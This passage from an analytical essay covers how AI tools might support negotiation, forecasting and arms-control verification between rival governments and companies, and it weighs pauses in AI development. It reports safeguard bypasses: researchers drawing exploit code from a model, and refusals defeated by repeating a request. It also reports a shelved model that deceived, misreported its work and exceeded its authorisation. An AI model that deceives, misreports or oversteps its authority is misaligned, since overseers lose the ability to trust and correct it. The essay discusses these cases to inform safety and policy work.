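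The June order also shows how hard it is for a government to oversee a company that understands the technology better. The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the order stopped hundreds of millions of people from using a model because of an ability that was already widely available. But Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so officials needed a way to check its claim themselves.

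The government created some of this gap itself. In February, after a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos in September (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Officials who can't use a leading model in their daily work will find it harder to judge what its developer tells them.

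### How long a lead lasts

Most people outside the leading companies can still use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can switch these off, but they are some months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months before them (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. It found GLM-5.2, released in June, equal to a closed model from February on cybersecurity and to one from December overall.

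In a May analysis, the research group Epoch AI used its own index to estimate the average gap in general ability at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The tests differ, so it is hard to say whether the gap has widened since AISI measured it.

These figures are also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because Chinese companies make both of the open models that AISI tested. That gap may now be growing. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

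An unnamed source told Reuters that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). American companies have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Much depends on Huawei's chips, and Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

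Most countries have no leading AI developer. In talks with the United States or China, they would have to choose between a system that the other side's companies control and an open one that is probably several months older.

### Does a gap make agreement harder?

Suppose better tools raise A's chance of winning in the original bargaining example from 0.6 to 0.9 and cut its cost of fighting from 20 to 5. A now expects 85 from a fight and demands at least that much. B expects to lose 10 by fighting, so it would give up the whole prize to avoid a fight. A deal is still possible, but the bargaining range shrinks from 40 to 15, and A has less to gain from seeking a deal.

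Secrecy does more damage than inequality here. If A's advantage comes from a model it hasn't released, B may still believe A's chance is 0.6. B will then concede at most 80 while A demands 85, so no deal is acceptable to both.

The weaker party may also turn down a good deal because it can't tell that the deal is good. In the original example, B expects only 20 from fighting. Suppose A's mediator offers B 35, but B worries that its lawyers and its older AI adviser have missed a loophole that would leave it with 5. If B puts the chance of this at *s*, the deal is worth 35 − 30*s* to B, which is less than 20 when *s* is above 0.5. Finding the draft fair wouldn't remove B's doubt, since the people Haiku represented also thought their deals were fair.

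A clear leader can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. A developer nine months ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still be first, but one two months ahead could not. On this view, a wider lead over China would give the United States more room for caution.

America's lead over China in AI is shared among several companies. Tom's Hardware reported that on one index of general ability in late November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. If Anthropic paused for six months, its American rivals would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The American companies would have to pause together to use the national lead for safety, so they face the same coordination problem. American officials have so far talked about keeping the lead rather than giving some of it up for safety.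 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, so companies in a close race can pause briefly, but not for months.

A growing gap can also be dangerous, because a country that expects to fall further behind has the same reason to act early as the declining power in the earlier example.

Wide release would narrow the gaps, but it would also spread dangerous abilities. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A developer can't recall an open model or keep anyone from removing its safeguards. But open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic,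 replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals can (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Giving defenders the strongest models first is a reasonable compromise if they use the time well. But about seven months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them. If open models catch up in four to seven months, many of those flaws will still be there for attackers to find.

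### Narrowing the gaps

Two governments could extend O'Keefe's equal-access clause from legal disputes to negotiations by giving both delegates the same model and computing budget. Giving the weaker side a better model would be preferable to handicapping the stronger one, because better agents may find more deals, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

An equal-access clause is hard to enforce against insiders. A could ask a secret model what to offer, then have the permitted delegate pass the offer on. Attestation would confirm that the delegate was the agreed one, but not who wrote its instructions. The clause also needs to survive an order like the one in June, so each side should hold its own copy of the model. That would probably require an open model or an exception to export controls. Equal access is easier to arrange between companies and their customers, where a court can demand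 records of which models a company used.

A jointly run mediator would reduce the need for equal delegates, because one system would search for terms for both sides. Rivals would distrust a mediator or an inspector that one of them had built. If they chose an open model, each could run its own copy and compare the proposals. They would give up several months of progress, but that seems worthwhile to get a mediator that neither side can switch off.

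The better-equipped side could still gain by working out what to tell the mediator. In the earlier trading example, the buyer did better by understating a value. A party whose private adviser can calculate such a lie has an advantage over one whose adviser can't. Letting each side demand proof of important claims would reduce this advantage, but only for claims that can be proved.

A public body could supply delegates to people or countries that can't afford good ones, much as legal aid supplies lawyers. Computing need not cost much. AISI estimated that, on cybersecurity tasks both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Keeping the delegates competitive would be harder, because a delegate's results depend on how it compares with its opponent, so the public body would have to replace delegates as opponents improved. Users would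 also have to tell this body their priorities and limits. Few people would want to do that in a dispute with their own government, and a small state would be wary of a service run by a large one. An international body would be easier to trust, as long as it could not read what users told their delegates.

Governments need their own expertise as well. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised American officials early access to important models, staff to help test them, and a large allocation of computing power. This would help, but regulators shouldn't have to depend on a company for the means to check it. AISI's and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that public bodies can do this kind of testing.

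Developers can also release a model's advisory functions while withholding the dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Fable. Smaller AI systems monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new monitoring system that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. This method works only while the developer controls access. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, and got past its occasional refusals by repeating the request.

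Developers can also separate advice from hacking more easily than from manipulation. A foreign ministry doesn't need to break into computers to compare treaty drafts, so a developer can block hacking and still allow help with the drafts. But a delegate can't find good trades without learning the priorities that a manipulator would exploit.

Releasing only the advisory functions would help poorer users and states forecast and negotiate, but it would not make their software safer. The organisations with full access could help by paying for patches to the open-source programs that everyone uses.

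## Whether the tools arrive in time

Wider access to these tools will help only if they work before a crisis begins. AI systems may gain dangerous abilities, such as attacking a rival's networks, before they gain those that make agreement possible, such as reliable inspection. Even if the tools exist in time, governments may not trust them enough to use them.

Suppose a model able to disable a rival's power grid appears in month 20, and an AI inspector that both sides trust appears in month 24. For four months, each government can attack but can't prove that it isn't preparing to. Finnveden thinks it is unclear which kind of ability will come first.

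### Which abilities come first

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight even if they could, in principle, prove their intentions and bind themselves to a treaty. Two were described earlier as obstacles to a jointly built successor: a developer that makes its system easier to inspect may fall behind its rival, and early systems may be able to start a war before they can examine one another. The third is that early systems may not notice that their own reasoning is leading them into conflict.

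The third reason is a limit on computation that may not go away with time. To learn how willing a complex party is to fight, a rival might have to simulate what that party would do in different situations, which would take a lot of computation. Clifton has in mind civilisations of AGIs in the far future. The limit matters less for a cap on training runs, because an inspector has to answer only one narrow question.

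Dangerous abilities may also come first because they don't need to be as reliable. An attacker can often try again after a failure, so a model that breaks into a network in half its attempts has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An inspector has to be right nearly every time, so a model that is right only half the time would be useless for inspection.

The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

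Suppose two governments need 24 months to build and install a monitoring system. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it will double six times during the build, a 64-fold increase. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow about 11-fold. Either way, engineers who designed the system to stop the cheating methods of month 0 would face much more capable cheaters in month 24.

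A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of how far reliability lags behind, assuming that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The tasks it completes 99% of the time are then only about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. Closing that gap takes just over six doublings of task length. Models would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time in about two years at the faster rate, or three and a half years at the slower one.

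These trends don't measure how dangerous a model is or how quickly governments change their procedures. A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly in software and research, where a program can score the result, and they provide little evidence about whether a model can persuade two hostile governments to settle, resist someone who is trying to fool it, or stay within its instructions.

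### From a capable model to routine use

Once a capable model exists, developers have to turn it into a reliable tool. Testers then need time to build a record of its performance, officials need legal authority to use it, and their staff have to make it part of their work. The table gives rough estimates for three kinds of tool. The estimates for mediation and hardware are based on very few cases.

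| Stage | Forecasting | Mediation | Verification hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Available for questions about the next few months | Available for small disputes, but not for international crises | Mostly unnecessary |
| Reliable tool | Weeks to months | Months, once a model is good enough | Months for a demonstration, years for chips that rivals trust |
| Tested record | 4 to 12 months for near-term questions, years for long-range ones | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years of attempts to break it |
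| Legal authority | Little needed for advice | Consent of every party | An international agreement, which could take months or decades |
| Routine use | Possibly years | Probably years | Years, if every site needs devices |

Of these tools, forecasting is the furthest along. The system that won the Metaculus Cup was quick to build, but one season is a short track record, and forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Long-range forecasts, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, take many years to test.

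An AI mediator builds a track record more slowly because treaty negotiations are rare and nobody can see what a human mediator would have achieved in the same talks. Companies can test their tools more easily. Walmart could try its AI delegate on many similar supplier contracts, where a bad deal did little harm. IFIT's tests suggest that in harder cases the models themselves are still an obstacle.

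Even after engineers built a demonstration device for verification, each government would want time to look for ways to defeat it, and factories would have to make enough devices for every site. The nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent. An international group of seismologists began designing a monitoring network in 1976 and ran its first worldwide trial in 1984. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Political disagreement caused much of the delay, so governments that both wanted a cap on AI training might move faster.

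The track records of AI tools also go out of date. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so an AI forecaster with a year's record may by then run on a different model. Governments could instead trust an organisation that tests each new model in the same way. Finnveden points out that a reputation takes a long time to earn, so people who want a trusted institution in several years may need to start it now.

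### Bringing the tools forward

Forethought replies that people can change the order in which abilities arrive. Companies will probably build the most profitable tools soon anyway, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months. The same effort might bring tools with less obvious markets forward by many months or even years. In the power grid example, the inspector would arrive before the weapon if it were built five months sooner.

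Forethought suggests several ways to do this:

- **Data.** Researchers could collect examples of mistakes in past decisions, or keep the working notes that show how experts reached their conclusions.
- **Evaluations.** A benchmark for negotiation tools would give developers a target and an automatic way to train towards it.
- **Computing power.** Companies and governments could reserve some for these tools, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.
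- **Early adoption.** Developers could build a trusted brand, better interfaces and privacy protections, so that institutions are ready to use a tool as soon as it works.

Some precautions need no new technology. Clifton suggests an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments the people supervising an AI system should encourage and which they should stop. The manual might keep an early system from making a disastrous threat before anyone understood the consequences, though it wouldn't solve the problem of clashing demands.

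Work on useful tools could also speed up AI in general. To limit this, Finnveden prefers getting more out of a model's existing abilities to giving it new ones. Building a program that helps an existing model search for evidence fits this preference, but training a more powerful model to make better forecasts doesn't. He adds that drawing out a model's hidden abilities helps people see how dangerous it is.

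Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI systems do most of the work of developing tools for finding out what is true. Two years before it was written, the main obstacle to such tools was model quality. Now many useful tools could work, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. Once AI automates that effort, anyone with enough computing power could build strong versions quickly. The remaining obstacles would be computing power, adoption, and the lack of a reliable way to tell whether some answers are right.

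Forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Philosophical arguments have no such clear test, so an automated process might learn to produce arguments that people find satisfying instead of correct ones. Mediation falls between the two, because parties can report whether they accept a deal but not whether the mediator missed a better one.

If Forethought is right, faster building will help less than it seems to. Suppose a tool needs 6 months to build, 12 to test, 9 to get legal authority and 3 to train staff, or 30 months in all. The danger it is meant to prevent arrives in month 28, so the tool is two months late. Automated research cuts the building time to half a month, and the total to 24.5 months. But the same automation brings the danger forward to month 20, so the tool is now 4.5 months late.

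Officials can save nine months, more than the engineers saved, by doing the legal work during testing and making approval conditional on the test results. The tool would then be ready after 15.5 months, 4.5 months before the danger arrives.

Early adoption carries a risk that Forethought calls trust lock-in. A mediocre tool that people adopt first may keep its position by recommending itself over better ones. Forethought isn't sure that adopting tools earlier makes this more likely, because some tool will always be first. It recommends systems that outsiders can audit, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes about which tool deserves trust.

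### What governments have adopted so far

Governments adopt AI most readily when they need nobody else's consent. Britain and the United States both have institutes that test leading models, and the African climate negotiators used AI to prepare their own positions. The US government can also act quickly to stop something, as it did in June with its order against Anthropic's new models.

Shared tools take longer to arrive. Three months after Trump promised an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the convention's working group had produced only draft reports. DNA screening took much longer, although the basic technology was available. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Sixteen years later, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the country had a national policy.

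Accuracy doesn't guarantee adoption either. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020, but it never became a routine part of their analysis, and they closed it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models for reasons unrelated to their performance.

This history supports Forethought's claim that adoption will be the main obstacle for tools that are easy to build. It doesn't show that every tool is becoming easy to build, since engineers still have to make and install verification hardware.

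A crisis can make governments move faster. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. They could set it up this quickly partly because it used teleprinters and cables that engineers already understood. Governments frightened by an AI disaster might accept inspections just as quickly, but only if someone had already built and tested the equipment. This is a good reason to fund such tools now, even though no government currently wants to use them.

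### Are today's systems dependable enough?

The proposal assumes intent alignment, and events in 2026 show that developers can't yet rely on it. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

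These faults would disqualify a model from most of the work in the proposal. A delegate that exceeds its authority could offer concessions its government never approved, and an inspector that misreports its work could certify records it hadn't read. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the model did fix an earlier problem with "laziness". It became more willing to work but less honest about the work, so greater ability doesn't reliably make a system more dependable.

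OpenAI found the faults before release and planned to train the model further instead of discarding it. By late November the company had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi. OpenAI evidently judged them good enough for customers, but a government would need a higher standard before trusting a model with its military secrets. Tests can also miss faults. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

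Some alignment researchers are more hopeful about what will follow if developers solve alignment, because an honest AI adviser would warn leaders that a race was likely to kill them, and only a few governments would have to agree to stop the race. But that help would come after people had to make the most important decisions about developing such systems. Leaders might also trust an adviser's judgement in a crisis because it was excellent at other work, as a general might trust a brilliant engineer to negotiate a ceasefire.

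Weaker systems could still do useful work if people can check their answers, limit what the systems send out and keep them from acting on their own. They could make forecasts that others score, compare treaty drafts, match the serial numbers of chips, count missiles in satellite images and sort reports for human inspectors. A mistake in these tasks would usually waste time rather than start a war. Governments shouldn't yet let AI systems sign agreements, impose penalties or control data centres.

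For these simpler tasks, a year-old model whose faults testers understand may be a better choice than the newest one. But a cheater may use a newer model. If the length of tasks that new models can handle doubles every four months, the cheater's model can handle tasks eight times as long as the inspector's model can. Governments could reduce this gap by relying on evidence that is hard to forge, such as fingerprints of network traffic, instead of on the inspector's cleverness.

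The safest early tools would mostly help with private information and negotiators' limited time. Tools that make promises binding need more dependable AI and would come later. Until then, an accurate forecast of a shift in power could still provoke an early attack.

### Could better cooperation bring problems closer?

Some alignment researchers also object that most future problems come from human activity, so anything that helps people work together better also makes those problems arrive sooner. On this view, improving cooperation is still a better tradeoff than some other ways to enhance human abilities, such as giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making people's beliefs more accurate.

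Tools that speed up negotiation could also speed up AI development. For example, a tool that let chip makers, power companies and AI developers agree on contracts in days instead of months would speed up the construction of data centres. If negotiation tools bring a treaty forward by six months and the next dangerous model by two, the world gains four months of protection. If those figures are reversed, it loses four months.

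The objection is strongest against general-purpose negotiation tools, which companies will pay for and probably adopt first. It is weak against a device that counts chip-hours for inspectors, because such a device doesn't help anyone build a better model. People who want to improve cooperation for safety should therefore favour tools that help rivals restrain themselves over tools that help everyone trade.

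### Slowing down to buy time

If the tools are late, developers could try to delay the danger. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a pause, because the world currently lacks them. They didn't ask for an immediate pause.

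Developers need time to build verification tools, but they can't trust one another to slow down until they have those tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, offered a partial solution when he signed. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The heads of the companies have since moved closer to the signatories. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his second essay on the subject. He proposed that US law require risk assessments before each new training run, independent audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. He also wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a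 new model to develop the next one.

The effect of such a pause depends on how often companies release new models. Suppose each generation takes six months and task length doubles every four months, so each generation brings one and a half doublings. A 90-day pause in every generation stretches the cycle to about nine months and the doubling time to six. Over the 24 months of the earlier example, task length would then grow 16-fold instead of 64-fold. A 60-day pause would reduce the growth to about 23-fold. Both figures assume that developers make no progress during the pause, which is unlikely.

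Anthropic has also acted alone, delaying pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security. Smaller research projects continue, so the delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei said he would extend it if the company wasn't ready by January.

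On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and a requirement that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, intent alignment and good coordination tools wouldn't be enough without a limit on the systems' intelligence.

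Any such limit needs a measurement that rivals can check. According to Zvi, OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A falling score would show that models were improving. But perplexity scores from pre-training would not reflect abilities that a developer adds later, and a developer could keep its best model out of the comparison.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law, according to Ya Libnan. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments more easily than small ones. Exempting small developers would address part of his complaint, but would also exempt some models whose safeguards users can remove after downloading them.

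A slowdown in one country also gives others time to catch up. If open models are four to seven months behind the leaders, two 90-day pauses could remove most of that lead. The lead would shrink less if the followers depend on copying the leaders' models, because they would slow down too. American companies may accept one pause without China, but they are unlikely to keep pausing unless they can see that Chinese companies are doing the same.

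A single pause of 60 to 90 days is long enough to build a forecaster, but too short to give it a year-long track record or to replace a generation of chips. Governments could use the first pause to install monitors at a few volunteer data centres and let each other's engineers try to defeat the monitors. They would then have some evidence of compliance when deciding whether to agree to a second pause.
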